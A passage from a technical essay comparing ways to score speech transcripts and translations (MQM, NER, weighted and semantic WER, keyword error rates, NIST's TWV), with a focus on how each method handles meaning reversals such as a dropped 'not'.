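Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for grading translations that came out of an EU-funded project about a decade ago. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out its current form. An evaluator marks each error in a sample of text, assigns it a type, such as mistranslation or omission, and gives it one of four severities:

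| Severity | Definition | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on these, for example through a significant change in meaning | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

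Users can also give some types of error more weight than others. With all types equal and N words in the sample, the basic score is

$$\text{MQM score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 25\,n_{\text{critical}}}{N}\right)$$

A 1,000-word leaflet with twelve minor errors (1 point each), three major errors (5 points each) and one critical error (25 points) would have a penalty of 52 points and a score of 94.8. Without the critical error, the penalty would be 27 points and the score 97.3. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might accept five penalty points per 1,000 words (a score of 99.5), and a buyer of technical help pages might accept 28 (a score of 97.2). The leaflet fails both standards, but it would pass as a help page without the critical error.

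Dividing by the number of words dilutes critical errors, just as it does in WER. A 5,000-word contract whose only error is critical has five penalty points per 1,000 words. It scores 99.5 and passes the legal standard, even though by definition the error makes the whole contract unfit for use. Many organisations avoid this result by failing any text that contains a critical error.

Text length also makes major errors harder to score. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that a single major mistranslation was enough to fail a one-page sample. For seven pages, the formula allowed seven times as many errors, but the buyer wanted to fail the sample at three or four. Lommel and colleagues therefore added a version of the score in which the number of tolerated errors grows more slowly than the length of the text.

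Researchers who use MQM don't agree on the weight of a critical error. *LQM* (2026), a variant of MQM, keeps it at 25. *xCOMET* (2023), an automatic metric that marks errors in translations, uses 10, as does *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), an entry in a competition to predict translation quality. Freitag and colleagues have no critical grade, so a reversal counts as a major error with a weight of 5. They reserve 25 for passages too garbled to mark. The marking instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) also have no grade above major, which covers both "seriously changed meaning" and text that is merely difficult to read.

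The choice of weights can change a ranking. If a minor error weighs 1, a translation whose only error is critical ranks above an equally long one with fifteen minor errors when a critical error weighs 10, but below it when a critical error weighs 25.

None of these papers derives its weights from a measurement of harm. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), Qian, Orăsan and colleagues graded how well translations of Chinese social media posts preserved emotion, and treated a switch to the opposite emotion as critical. For each of four sets of weights, they repeatedly drew pairs of random samples and measured how similar the two samples' rankings were. The set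 with a critical weight of 10 had an average correlation of 0.27, and the sets with 9, 15 and 25 had about 0.05. Even 0.27 is weak. More importantly, stability is the wrong test here, because a ranking that ignores reversals can be perfectly stable.

Some variants also limit how low a score can go. *MQM-APE* (2024) sets a floor of −25 for each segment, usually a sentence. One critical error reaches that floor, so a sentence with two reversals scores the same as a sentence with one. In *LQM* the floor is zero. A critical error reduces the score of any text of 25 words or fewer to zero, but the same error may barely change the score of a book.

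### Live subtitles: the NER model

Broadcasters produce live subtitles either automatically or with the help of people. Some employ stenographers, and others employ respeakers, who listen to a programme and repeat it clearly to a speech recogniser. The NER model grades the result. Its name comes from the letters in its formula:

$$\text{NER accuracy} = \frac{N - E - R}{N} \times 100$$

N is the number of words in the subtitles. E is the penalty for edition errors, which happen when someone shortens or rephrases the speech badly, and R is the penalty for recognition errors. Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality*, give the three grades:

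| Grade | Definition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Does not affect comprehension | 0.25 |
| Standard | Causes confusion and loss of information | 0.5 |
| Serious | Introduces misleading but credible information | 1 |

Rephrasing that loses no information does not lower the score, whereas WER counts every changed word as an error. Subtitles need 98% to pass, a threshold that researchers set after tests with viewers. Official guidelines in Canada, the UK and Spain include the model, and Canada's regulator has required broadcasters to reach 98% since 2019.

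The model separates errors that lose meaning from errors that change it, so most reversals get the most severe grade. But *Respeaking*, by GALMA, the University of Vigo research group that works on the model, also defines the grades by whether viewers can recognise the error. They can recognise minor errors, while serious ones go unrecognised because they look correct. Using that criterion is defensible for live subtitles, which nobody corrects and viewers see for only a few seconds, but it would not suit a transcript that an editor checks against the recording.

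Suppose 1,000 words of subtitles contain 24 minor, 12 standard and 2 serious errors. The penalty is 6 + 6 + 2 = 14, so the accuracy is 98.6% and the subtitles pass. A serious error counts as much as four minor ones, whereas a critical error under MQM's default weights counts as much as 25. Subtitles with 20 serious errors in 1,000 words and no other errors would therefore still score 98%, even though they would contain three false statements a minute at 150 words a minute.

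Real subtitles have far fewer serious errors, but NER accuracy does not reliably indicate how many. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2020) compared six versions of the subtitles for each of three ten-minute clips, two from stenographers, two from respeakers and two from automatic systems. The last column is the number of errors multiplied by the published share of serious ones.

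| Method | NER accuracy | All errors | Share serious | Serious errors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stenographers | 99.1% | 307 | 4% | 12 |
| Respeakers | 98.6% | 438 | 3% | 13 |
| Automatic | 96.3% | 1,295 | 1% | 13 |

The automatic systems made four times as many errors as the stenographers, but roughly as many serious ones. The shares are rounded, so the automatic systems' true number of serious errors could be anywhere from 7 to 19. The near tie also didn't hold in a similar comparison a year later, when the human subtitles had about two serious errors and the automatic ones about eighteen. The automatic subtitles averaged 96.3% accuracy in both years, even though they had about as many serious errors as the human subtitles in the first test and nine times as many in the second.

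Grading takes time because a person has to compare the subtitles with the speech and judge each difference. Romero-Fresco and Fresno (2023) reported that an early attempt to automate the model had a 40% success rate. The automated version did well on minor errors but sometimes failed to distinguish lost meaning from changed meaning, which is what an evaluator most needs to do when looking for reversals.

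### Categories of critical error

Another approach is to ignore ordinary errors and label only the dangerous ones. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, ran a task in 2021 in which systems had to predict whether a translated sentence contained a critical error. The organisers defined five categories, and Al Sharou and Specia added the last two in this table:

| Code | What goes wrong in the translation |
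|---|---|
| TOX | It adds, removes or changes hate, violence, profanity or abuse |
| SAF | It changes the meaning in a way that creates a health or safety risk |
| NAM | It loses or changes the name of a person, organisation or place |
| SEN | It adds or removes a negation, or reverses the sentiment |
| NUM | It changes or drops a number, date, time or unit, so that someone might miss an appointment, for example |
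| INS | It gives instructions that would not lead to the intended result, for reasons other than negation |
| OTH | It changes the meaning critically in another way, such as swapping subject and object |

Polarity flips belong in SEN, and swapped roles in OTH. The categories describe the kind of error, not its severity, so they can supplement a severity scale but can't replace one. They also overlap, since a lost "not" in "do not take with alcohol" fits both SEN and SAF. Al Sharou and Specia asked annotators to record only one category per sentence, for the first critical error they found, so counting only the SEN labels will miss some lost negations.

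The WMT organisers had found that annotators often disagreed about what was critical. Al Sharou and Specia then tested agreement under detailed guidelines, using 100 English sentences and three translators each for Chinese, Italian and Arabic. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic on whether a translation contained a critical error, but only 0.62, 0.55 and 0.42 on which category the error belonged to. The Chinese figures may be too high because two of the annotators may have worked together. Agreement on SEN, the category that covers reversals, was around zero, probably because the translators rarely chose it, so the study doesn't show whether people recognise reversals consistently. The results do suggest that a yes-or-no judgement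 about harm is more reliable than a choice among seven labels.

### Three ways to combine the grades

After grading, an evaluator has a count of errors at each level of severity. The usual next step is a weighted sum. If errors of kind k occur $n_k$ times in N words and each one costs $w_k$, then

$$\text{expected cost per word} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

A weighted sum multiplies how often each kind of error occurs by a penalty for its consequences, then adds the results. MQM and NER accuracy both subtract such a sum from a perfect score, and WER is the special case in which every error has a penalty of 1. Using a weighted sum means assuming that two errors are twice as bad as one, and that enough ordinary errors can outweigh any reversal. The buyer who wanted to fail a seven-page sample at the third or fourth major error rejected the first assumption. A weighted sum also uses one average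 penalty for each grade, which is right only if the test contains about the same mix of errors as real use.

A gate is a limit on one kind of error that a system must meet regardless of its average score. An evaluator might reject every system that makes more than five reversals per 10,000 words and rank the rest by WER. This rule assumes that no improvement elsewhere can make up for exceeding the limit. It also treats a system just under the limit as no worse than one with no reversals, apart from the small effect on WER.

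A gate that applies to whole documents, such as "no reversals in any note", is much stricter for long documents than for short ones. If a system makes ten reversals per 10,000 words and they fall at random, about 82% of 200-word notes will have none, but only about 37% of 1,000-word notes will. It is therefore better to state the limit as a rate.

The evaluator can also report each rate separately, without a total. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide how many ordinary errors equal one reversal, but readers must be able to decide this themselves. Separate rates rank two systems only when one is at least as good as the other on every rate.

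### The break-even weight

This choice can change which system wins, as it does for A and B, the invented speech recognisers from the first section. On the same 10,000 words, A made 400 errors, including ten reversals, and B made 600, including two. Separate rates produce no winner, because A has fewer ordinary errors and B has fewer reversals. A gate that allows up to five reversals rejects A, while one that allows up to twelve admits both, and A then wins because its WER is lower.

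For a weighted sum, let an ordinary error cost 1 and a reversal cost w:

$$\text{cost of A} = 390 + 10w \qquad\qquad \text{cost of B} = 598 + 2w$$

The two scores are equal when 8w = 208, so w = 26. A is better below that weight and B above it.

| Severity weight of a reversal | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in WER) | 400 | 600 | A |
| 4 (serious against minor in NER) | 430 | 606 | A |
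| 10 (critical against minor in some versions of MQM) | 490 | 618 | A |
| 25 (the MQM default) | 640 | 648 | A |
| 26 | 650 | 650 | Tie |
| 100 | 1,390 | 798 | B |

None of the published weights would lead to choosing B. The comparison is loose, since a wrong word in a transcript is not the same as a minor error in a translation. But it shows that grading errors by severity doesn't guarantee that reversals will affect the result.

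The weight at which two systems tie is the break-even weight. For any two systems,

$$w^* = \frac{O_B - O_A}{R_A - R_B}$$

where O is the number of ordinary errors and R the number of reversals on the same test. If people disagree about what a reversal costs, evaluators should report this number. It replaces the question "how bad is a reversal?" with the easier question "is a reversal worse than 26 ordinary errors?" Two people who put the cost at 50 and 500 can still agree to buy B.

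Converting the weight into time can help. If an ordinary error delays a reader by five seconds, 26 of them add up to a little over two minutes. A hospital would almost certainly consider a reversed clinical statement worse, on average, than that delay. A company that searches recorded calls for mentions of its products might consider a reversal much less serious than the delay, so it would do better with A.

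If the direction of a reversal matters, the evaluator has to count each direction separately. Suppose that two of A's reversals and both of B's hide an allergy, while A's other eight invent one. Both systems then hide two allergies, so B's apparent safety advantage comes entirely from avoiding invented allergies, the less harmful kind of reversal. B is better only if an invented allergy is weighted more than 26 times as heavily as an ordinary error.

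Small counts also make the break-even weight unstable. If A had made eight reversals and B four, with the same total errors, the break-even weight would have been 51 instead of 26. The same problem affects a 2018 comparison by Romero-Fresco and Fresno, who tested recognisers from Microsoft and Google on British television programmes. Microsoft's made about 21 errors a minute, of which 2% were serious, and Google's about 28, of which 1% were serious. NER accuracy was 96% for Microsoft and 95.5% for Google, yet Google's probably made fewer serious errors, 0.28 a minute against 0.42. For Google to score higher, a serious error would have to count about ten times as much as it does now, with NER's other weights unchanged. But the percentages are rounded, so the true multiple could be as low as four. Google's recogniser may even have made as many serious errors as Microsoft's, in which case no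 multiple would put it ahead. Evaluators should therefore report a range for the break-even weight along with the raw counts.

### Mean scores and critical errors in translations of Galen

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually complete data for comparing these methods. The study tested 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on twenty passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten passages came from *On Mixtures*, a work of medical theory, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two experts marked each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, then resolved their disagreements.

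The study used MQM with the default weights and passed any translation that scored at least 87. It also reported results with a rule that failed every translation containing a critical error, whatever its score.

| Text | Mean score | Critical errors | Passed on score alone | Passed with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures* | 95.2 | 5 | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Drug recipes | 79.9 | 57 | 19 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

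The mean score worked reasonably well here. It correctly showed that the recipes were much harder, and all twelve translations that failed on score alone contained a critical error. But nine of the 48 that passed also contained one. A translation with one critical and two minor errors scored 90.1, while another with four major and seven minor errors but no critical ones scored 89.6. Both had 27 penalty points, and their scores differ only because the passages differ in length.

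The mean was less informative once the three worst recipe passages were excluded. Those passages accounted for 49 of the 57 critical errors. Without them, the mean score for the recipes was 93.1, only 2.1 points below *On Mixtures*. Yet 62% of the remaining recipe translations were free of critical errors, compared with 87% for *On Mixtures*. Someone who looked only at the means would conclude that the models translated the easier recipes almost as safely as the theoretical text.

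On *On Mixtures*, Gemini had a higher mean score than Claude, 97.1 against 96.2, but Gemini made one critical error and Claude made none. In the published error counts, Claude has 38 minor and 13 major errors, or 103 penalty points. Gemini has 30 minor and six major errors, or 60 points, plus the critical one. The break-even weight is therefore about 43, and Claude comes out ahead if a critical error is worth more minor errors than that. Gemini's lead depends on the weight of 25 used here, though a single critical error is too little evidence for choosing between the models.

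A critical error lowers the score less in a longer passage. Zainaldin and colleagues classed scores of 95 or more as a "high pass", and no translation with a critical error got one, because one such error lowered the score by about nine points in passages of this length. In a passage twice as long, it would lower the score by less than five, so a translation with a critical error could earn a high pass.

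Zainaldin and colleagues recommend the gate for readers who can't check the Greek, and suggest that the score alone may suit experts who can spot and correct an isolated error. This is sensible because the gate protects readers from errors they won't notice. But the study is only indirect evidence about reversals, because at least 42 of the 57 critical errors in the recipes involved minerals, plants or the properties of drugs, and a wrong plant name can be dangerous without reversing the meaning.

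### Objections to severity weights

Severity weights are subjective, as their critics say, but the equal weights in WER are also a choice, and few people who rely on transcripts would defend it.

The objection applies more strongly to the grades. Readers can recompute a score with a different weight, but not an evaluator's judgement that an error was major rather than critical. Lommel and colleagues accept that trained linguists disagree about individual sentences, but argue that their overall ratings converge on larger samples. They recommend more than 3,400 words for a rating with low variability. This helps little with rare errors, because a 3,400-word sample from system B would contain fewer than one reversal on average. Evaluators could therefore agree on its overall score without having to agree about a reversal.

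Some evidence also suggests that weights matter less than who does the grading. Freitag and colleagues compared their MQM scores for translations from English into German with the official WMT ratings. One of the three human translations ranked last out of ten in the WMT ratings but third under MQM, behind only the other two human translations. Professional translators who simply rated each sentence from 0 to 6 also ranked the three human translations highest, so a simple average of expert ratings may be good enough for an overall ranking. Sanders and Le's finding that extra weight on keywords didn't improve their predictions also supports this. Neither study tested whether a simple average would reveal a difference in rare reversals, and the arithmetic of systems A and B suggests that it often wouldn't.

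Vendors may choose weights that favour their own products. The maker of system A could use a weight of 10, the maker of B could use 100, and each could truthfully advertise the better severity-weighted score. Fixing the weights before the test prevents this, and publishing the number of errors at each grade lets buyers apply their own weights. The break-even weight also helps because it doesn't require anyone to choose a weight. But a vendor that grades its own errors can still call a reversal minor, so the graders should be independent and shouldn't know which system they are grading.

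The hardest objection to answer is that severity scores are difficult to compare. Two papers can both report MQM scores while one counts a reversal as 5 and the other as 25. Lommel and colleagues propose rescaling scores so that every client's limit falls on the same pass mark. If a client allows 20 penalty points per 1,000 words and the pass mark is 85, each penalty point lowers the rescaled score by 15/20 = 0.75 points. A text with 15.6 penalty points per 1,000 words then loses 11.7 and scores 88.3. This makes reports easier to read, but the score now measures a text against one client's standard, so a contract and a help page that both score 88 may differ greatly in quality. WER is still better for comparing results between laboratories or across years, and an evaluator who has graded the errors in a transcript can easily report it alongside the counts.

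## Counting important words separately or giving them more weight

Grading errors by severity requires a person to read each one. A less laborious option keeps the automatic word alignment used to compute WER and changes only how much each word counts. The evaluator can give important words more weight in a single score or report a separate error rate for them.

### Weighted word error rate

In 2005 Nanjo, Misu and Kawahara, in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding considering Word Significance for Information Retrieval System*, defined a weighted word error rate for a system that searched software help pages by voice:

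$$\text{weighted WER} = \frac{V_S + V_D + V_I}{V_N}$$

V_N is the total weight of the words in the reference, V_D is the weight of the deleted words, and V_I is the weight of the inserted words. For a substitution, V_S is the weight of the correct words or of the words that replaced them, whichever is larger. If every word weighs 1, the result is ordinary WER.

If "not" has a weight of 10 and every other word has a weight of 1, the ten-word sentence from the first section, "um the patient should not take the blue tablets today", has a total weight of 19. Dropping "not" then gives a weighted WER of 10/19, or 53%, while dropping "um" gives 1/19, or 5%. Plain WER is 10% for either error.

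Weights also enter the denominator, so opposite errors can get different scores in single sentences. Suppose "didn't" weighs 10 and every other word weighs 1. If a recogniser turns "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that", the error weighs 10 and the reference weighs 5, so the score is 200%. The opposite error also weighs 10, but its reference weighs 14, so the score is 71%. The difference disappears if the evaluator adds up the weights over the whole test set before dividing, which is a good reason not to average the scores of individual sentences.

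For systems A and B, the invented recognisers with ten and two reversals, weighted WER is the weighted sum from the previous section divided by a constant, so the break-even weight is still 26. Both systems score 4.3% at that weight. The imaginary system that dropped all 200 negation cues scores 35%, although its unweighted WER is 2%.

### Where the weights come from

Search engines have long weighted words by rarity, and Nanjo and colleagues started from the usual formula, tf-idf. It multiplies how often a word occurs in a document by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. If "not" occurs in 900 of 1,000 documents, the second factor is log(1000/900), or about 0.1. For a drug name in five documents, it is about 5.3, fifty times as much. Rarity helps show what a document is about, but weighting by it gives "not" one of the lowest weights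 of any word. In their scheme, a word gained weight by being among the five most distinctive words of many documents. Words that never made a top five got a weight of 1, and "not" would almost certainly have been one of them.

They also used the weights to choose among the recogniser's 100 most likely transcripts of each spoken query, picking the one with the lowest expected weighted error. With weights that combined rarity and a measure of how well each phrase fitted the help pages, WER rose from 19.3% to 20.3%, but the share of successful searches also rose, from 60.5% to 61.7%. This is the hoped-for pattern, but the gain is six more successful searches out of 499. Rarity weights alone gave one fewer success than no weights.

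Another method chooses weights so that the error rate reflects how much harm the errors cause. In *Automatic Estimation of Word Significance oriented for Speech-based Information Retrieval* (2008), Shichiri, Nanjo and Yoshimi ran a web search twice for each of 107 misrecognised queries, once with the correct words and once with the recogniser's. They then adjusted the weights until weighted WER matched the loss in search quality as closely as possible. The correlation with that loss was 0.12 for plain WER, 0.22 for an error rate that counted all keywords equally, and 0.97 for WER with the fitted weights.

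The last figure is much too optimistic because the test used the same 107 queries that had set the weights, and Shichiri and colleagues acknowledge the risk of over-fitting. The approach is still right in principle because it ties weights to consequences, but the weights ignore any consequences that the chosen outcome doesn't measure. This search engine used only nouns, so losing a "not" didn't harm its results, and the correct weight for "not" would have been zero. A hospital would need to base the weights on harm to patients and have enough examples of lost negations to estimate their effect.

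Evaluators can also base weights on human ratings. The National Center for Accessible Media, at the Boston television station WGBH, derived weights for caption errors from surveys in which viewers rated how serious each error was. According to *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024), the exact weights were later lost because of a patent dispute, so anyone who uses the metric now has to approximate them from the survey results. *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts* (2018) collected human ratings of individual words so that a model could learn to predict the importance of other words. Both approaches have a better basis than weighting words by rarity, although viewers' ratings of television caption errors may be a poor guide to the seriousness of errors in a prescription.

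### Semantic-WER and Embedding Error Rate

Some metrics give a substitution a smaller penalty when the two words are more similar. They compare the words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent words. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

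Semantic-WER, the metric that Roy proposed in 2021, combines this with a list of important words. The list holds named entities (people, places, organisations) and words that express sentiment. With N for the number of words in the reference, the first step assigns these costs:

| Error | Cost |
|---|---|
| A listed word is replaced or dropped | 1/N |
| A name that the speaker spelled out is wrong | The share of its letters that are wrong, divided by N |
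| Any other word is replaced | 0 if the similarity is above 0.6, otherwise 1/N |
| Any other word is dropped | 1/N |
| A word is inserted | 1 divided by the number of words in the transcript |

The second step adds a penalty for errors on listed words. It takes the accuracy that remains after the first step, divides it by the number of words other than the wrong listed ones, and multiplies the result by an importance weight, which is 1 by default. In "I love Switzerland" with the country misspelt, the first step gives 1/3. The remaining 2/3, shared between two words, adds another 1/3, for a total of 2/3. (Roy's printed formulas omit the division by N for substitutions, but his worked examples come out only with it.) In general, a single error on a listed word costs

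$$\frac{1 + \text{importance weight}}{N}$$

The word "not" isn't a name, and most lists of sentiment words leave it out. Unless the evaluator adds it, dropping it from the tablet sentence adds 1/10 to the error score, as in WER. If "not" is on the list, the penalty doubles to 2/10. An inserted "not" gets no extra penalty either way, because the list applies only to words in the reference. The metric can handle substitutions worse than WER does. If "didn't" replaces an unlisted "did" and the two embeddings are similar enough, which is likely, the reversal adds nothing to the error score.

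Roy tested the metric by having ten people rate transcripts of sixty sentences read by a speech synthesiser. Semantic-WER's correlation with their ratings was mostly between 0.7 and 0.85, while WER's was below 0.7. However, every error in the test was a replaced or dropped named entity, so the result doesn't show how well the metric handles negation errors.

Embedding Error Rate, from Bañeras-Roux and colleagues, is simpler. It counts errors as WER does, except that a substitution counts as 0.1 instead of 1 if the two words' embeddings have a similarity above 0.4. Deletions and insertions still count as 1, so losing "not" adds as much to the score as losing "the". Opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in much the same contexts. If their similarity exceeds 0.4, swapping them adds only a tenth as much as dropping "the". On French broadcasts,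 Embedding Error Rate had a correlation of 0.97 with WER, so the two metrics mostly gave the same information.

The same team's Part-of-speech Error Rate replaces each word with its grammatical class, such as noun or verb, and computes WER on the classes. It is useful for studying grammar but nearly useless for detecting reversals, because "hypertension" and "hypotension" are both nouns and swapping them doesn't raise the error rate. *H_eval* (2022) combines semantic distance for keywords with an error rate for the remaining words, so its treatment of "not" depends first on whether "not" qualifies as a keyword.

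For the tablet sentence, the costs of a single dropped word compare as follows:

| Measure | "not" dropped | "the" dropped |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 10% | 10% |
| Weighted WER, "not" weighs 10 | 53% | 5% |
| Weighted WER, "patient" and "tablets" weigh 10 | 4% | 4% |
| Semantic-WER, "not" unlisted | 10% | 10% |
| Semantic-WER, "not" listed | 20% | 10% |
| Embedding Error Rate | 10% | 10% |
| Part-of-speech Error Rate | 10% | 10% |

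Only the two versions in which someone decided beforehand that "not" matters penalize losing it more than losing "the". Scoring by embeddings or word rarity doesn't include that judgment.

### Reporting a separate rate

Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, object to weights because nobody can say whether an important word should cost 2, 5 or 10, and the answer would differ between subtitles and in-car controls. They use a list instead, on which every phrase counts equally, and publish the result beside WER. Their keyword error rate compares how often each phrase occurs in the reference and in the transcript:

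$$\text{keyword error rate} = \frac{\text{missing occurrences} + \text{extra occurrences}}{\text{occurrences in the reference}}$$

They tested seven current recognisers on ten hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly podcasts and technical discussions, with product names, organisations and technical terms as keywords. On the English half, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a slightly lower WER than StepAudio 3 (5.9% against 6.3%) but about twice the keyword error rate (14.9% against 7.5%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen, because the team chose many of the clips because Qwen and two other systems did badly on them. On half an hour of speech chosen without regard to any system's output, Qwen's keyword error rate across both languages was 15.7% and StepAudio's was 10.7%, with overlapping margins of error. A keyword error rate will also look high next to WER when many keywords are phrases, since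 one wrong word makes the whole phrase count as an error.

Comparing totals can miss negation errors. If a recogniser loses three instances of "not" in a long consultation and wrongly adds three elsewhere, the totals match and the keyword error rate is zero. This will seldom happen with clips of about 24 seconds, as here, but for long recordings the evaluator should compare sentence by sentence or use the word alignment.

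*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) keeps the alignment. Its program cleans both texts, deletes everything that is not on a list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury, and computes WER on what remains. It treats a term of several words as one unit, so "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" counts as one full error, with no credit for "insulin". But the list has no negation cues. When "no pain" becomes "pain", the program reduces both texts to "pain" and finds no error. Evaluators can supply a different list, and anyone using the tool for clinical notes should at least add "no", "not", "never", "without" and "denies".

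Other measures report recall, as Schrottenbacher and colleagues did for negation cues and number words. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) counts a name or term as correct only if every word in it is right. In *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to values that software needs to be exact, such as phone numbers, amounts and file paths. They had people record 300 workplace passages containing 1,482 such values and tested 19 systems on the recordings.

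The system with the lowest WER, 4.3%, recovered 84.5% of the values and ranked twelfth of 19 on recovery. The system with the highest recovery, 91.8%, had a WER of 5.9%. Across all 19 systems, the rank correlation between WER and recovery was −0.28, where −1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. An earlier version of the study, with 12 systems and a WER that penalised "212" for "two one two", found a correlation of −0.73. Agreement was weak in this test, but it depends heavily on which systems are included and how WER treats formatting.

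Baumgartner and colleagues also report the share of recordings in which every value is right, which was 68.7% at best. This share is closer to what a user experiences, but it falls as recordings contain more values. Pooled over all systems, it was 63.5% for passages with three values and 41.4% for those with seven or eight, although the recovery rate per value hardly changed. Both measures make errors in important words visible, but neither ranks them by consequence. As they point out, a wrong dose and a wrong test path count as one error each.

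### The price of a false alarm

Recall alone is easy to cheat, because a recogniser that wrote "not" after every verb would have perfect recall for "not". The evaluator also has to count false additions, and either report them separately or decide how many of them equal one miss.

NIST made that decision for keyword search, in which a system looks for given words in hours of recorded speech. NIST's *OpenKWS13 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2013) defines the term-weighted value:

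$$\text{TWV} = 1 - (P_{\text{miss}} + \beta\, P_{\text{FA}}), \qquad \beta = \frac{C}{V}\left(\frac{1}{P_{\text{kw}}} - 1\right)$$

A keyword's miss rate is the share of its occurrences that the system fails to find. Its false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the difference between the seconds of speech and the number of true occurrences, which treats each second as one chance for a false alarm. P_miss and P_FA are the averages of these rates over all keywords that occur at least once. NIST set the cost C of a false alarm at 0.1, the value V of a correct detection at 1, and the assumed frequency of a keyword at 1 in 10,000, which makes β 999.9. A perfect system scores 1, a system that reports nothing scores 0, and scores can be negative with no lower limit.

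A β of nearly 1,000 looks like a huge penalty for false alarms, but the actual price depends on how common the word is. In ten hours of speech (36,000 seconds), one miss and one false alarm lower a keyword's own score by these amounts:

| Occurrences of the keyword | One miss | One false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.028 |
| 36 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.029 |

For a name spoken once, a miss lowers the score as much as 36 false alarms. But for "not", which could easily occur 1,000 times in ten hours, one false alarm lowers the score as much as 29 misses. That weighting might suit a program that raises an alert at each detection, but it makes no sense for a medical record, where a lost "not" can be as dangerous as an added one. Replacing the assumed frequency with the word's real one fixes this. At 1,000 occurrences in 36,000 seconds, β falls to 3.5, and a false alarm counts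 a tenth as much as a miss, which matches the ratio of C to V. Setting C equal to V would then give the two errors equal weight.

Averaging over keywords also gives each one equal weight, however often it occurs. If "never" occurs ten times and "not" 1,000 times, missing one "never" lowers the average as much as missing 100 uses of "not". This suits a search tool, whose users care about each query, better than a transcript, whose readers need every sentence to be right. NIST's *Open Speech Analytic Technologies 2020 Evaluation Plan* (2020), which covered simulated emergency-service communications, used term-weighted value for keyword search and plain WER for transcription.

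### Reversals that a word list misses

A transcript can keep every negation cue and still attach one to the wrong clause. Suppose a doctor asks about allergies and the patient answers, "No. Chest pain since Monday." If the recogniser leaves out the full stop, the record reads "No chest pain since Monday". Every word is correct, and normalisation removes punctuation before scoring, so WER is 0% and cue recall is 100%.

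Aligning the important words in order helps catch errors in which a word moves. If a language model rewrites "asthma but no pain" as "no asthma but pain", comparing word totals finds no error. A version of MedWER with "no" on its list would compare "asthma, no, pain" with "no, asthma, pain" and find two errors.

People can check what a negation applies to. Schrottenbacher and colleagues had annotators mark the negation cues in their German interviews and the words each cue affected. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for the cues and 0.81 for the affected words. Automating the check is harder. Models trained on existing negation data varied widely in performance and did worse on these interviews than a model trained on the interviews. The negation error rate in *Beyond WER* also measures more than cue recall, because it ties each negation to a particular symptom or drug.

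The larger gap is errors that reverse meaning without changing a negation cue. If "hypotension" becomes "hypertension", cue recall stays the same. Scoring against a list of medical terms catches the error but counts it the same as a misspelling that any doctor would understand. *Beyond WER* includes similar cases from clinical recordings. One patient could climb three or four "flights" of stairs before feeling breathless, but the noisy transcript said "steps". In another transcript, two hours of pain became two days. An evaluator can list dangerous pairs, such as hypo- and hyper-, increase and decrease, or before and after, and count the swaps directly, but this misses any pair that nobody thought to list.

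Cue recall can also fall when a cue is lost but the rest of the sentence still carries its meaning. If a patient says "No, I don't smoke" and the transcript has "I don't smoke", cue recall for that sentence is 50% even though the meaning is intact. The evaluator therefore still has to read the missed cases.

### When to use a word list

A list works best when the evaluator knows the dangerous words in advance and needs a score that others can reproduce years later, as in a purchasing contract or a check that a software update hasn't made negation errors more common. Behling argues for a fixed list because metrics that use a model to find medical terms can change whenever the model does, so two laboratories can score the same transcripts differently. His tool fixes the exact version of the text-cleaning program and tests it against stored examples, so an update that would alter published scores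 fails.

Fixing the list limits coverage because the score excludes any term that is not on it. Behling's list contained 73% of the words in the generic names of drugs dispensed in British Columbia, or 79% after he removed truncated and abbreviated entries. Negation cues are much easier to list because a language has few of them. The choice of list also needs the same safeguards as the choice of weights, since a vendor who knows the list can tune a recogniser to favour its words.

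Plain WER still has one clear statistical advantage, because it counts every word and important words are rare. In the 57 mock consultations that Behling used, only 2.7% of the words were medical terms, so the margin of error was nearly three percentage points on those terms, compared with at most one on WER. One of the four systems had a WER of 42.8%, about twice that of the others, yet its error rate on medical terms was indistinguishable from theirs. Only one of the six pairs of systems differed detectably on medical terms. Negation cues make up a similar share of speech, so ranking systems by their error rate on those cues will also take far more recordings than ranking them by WER.

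## Why embedding similarity often misses a negation

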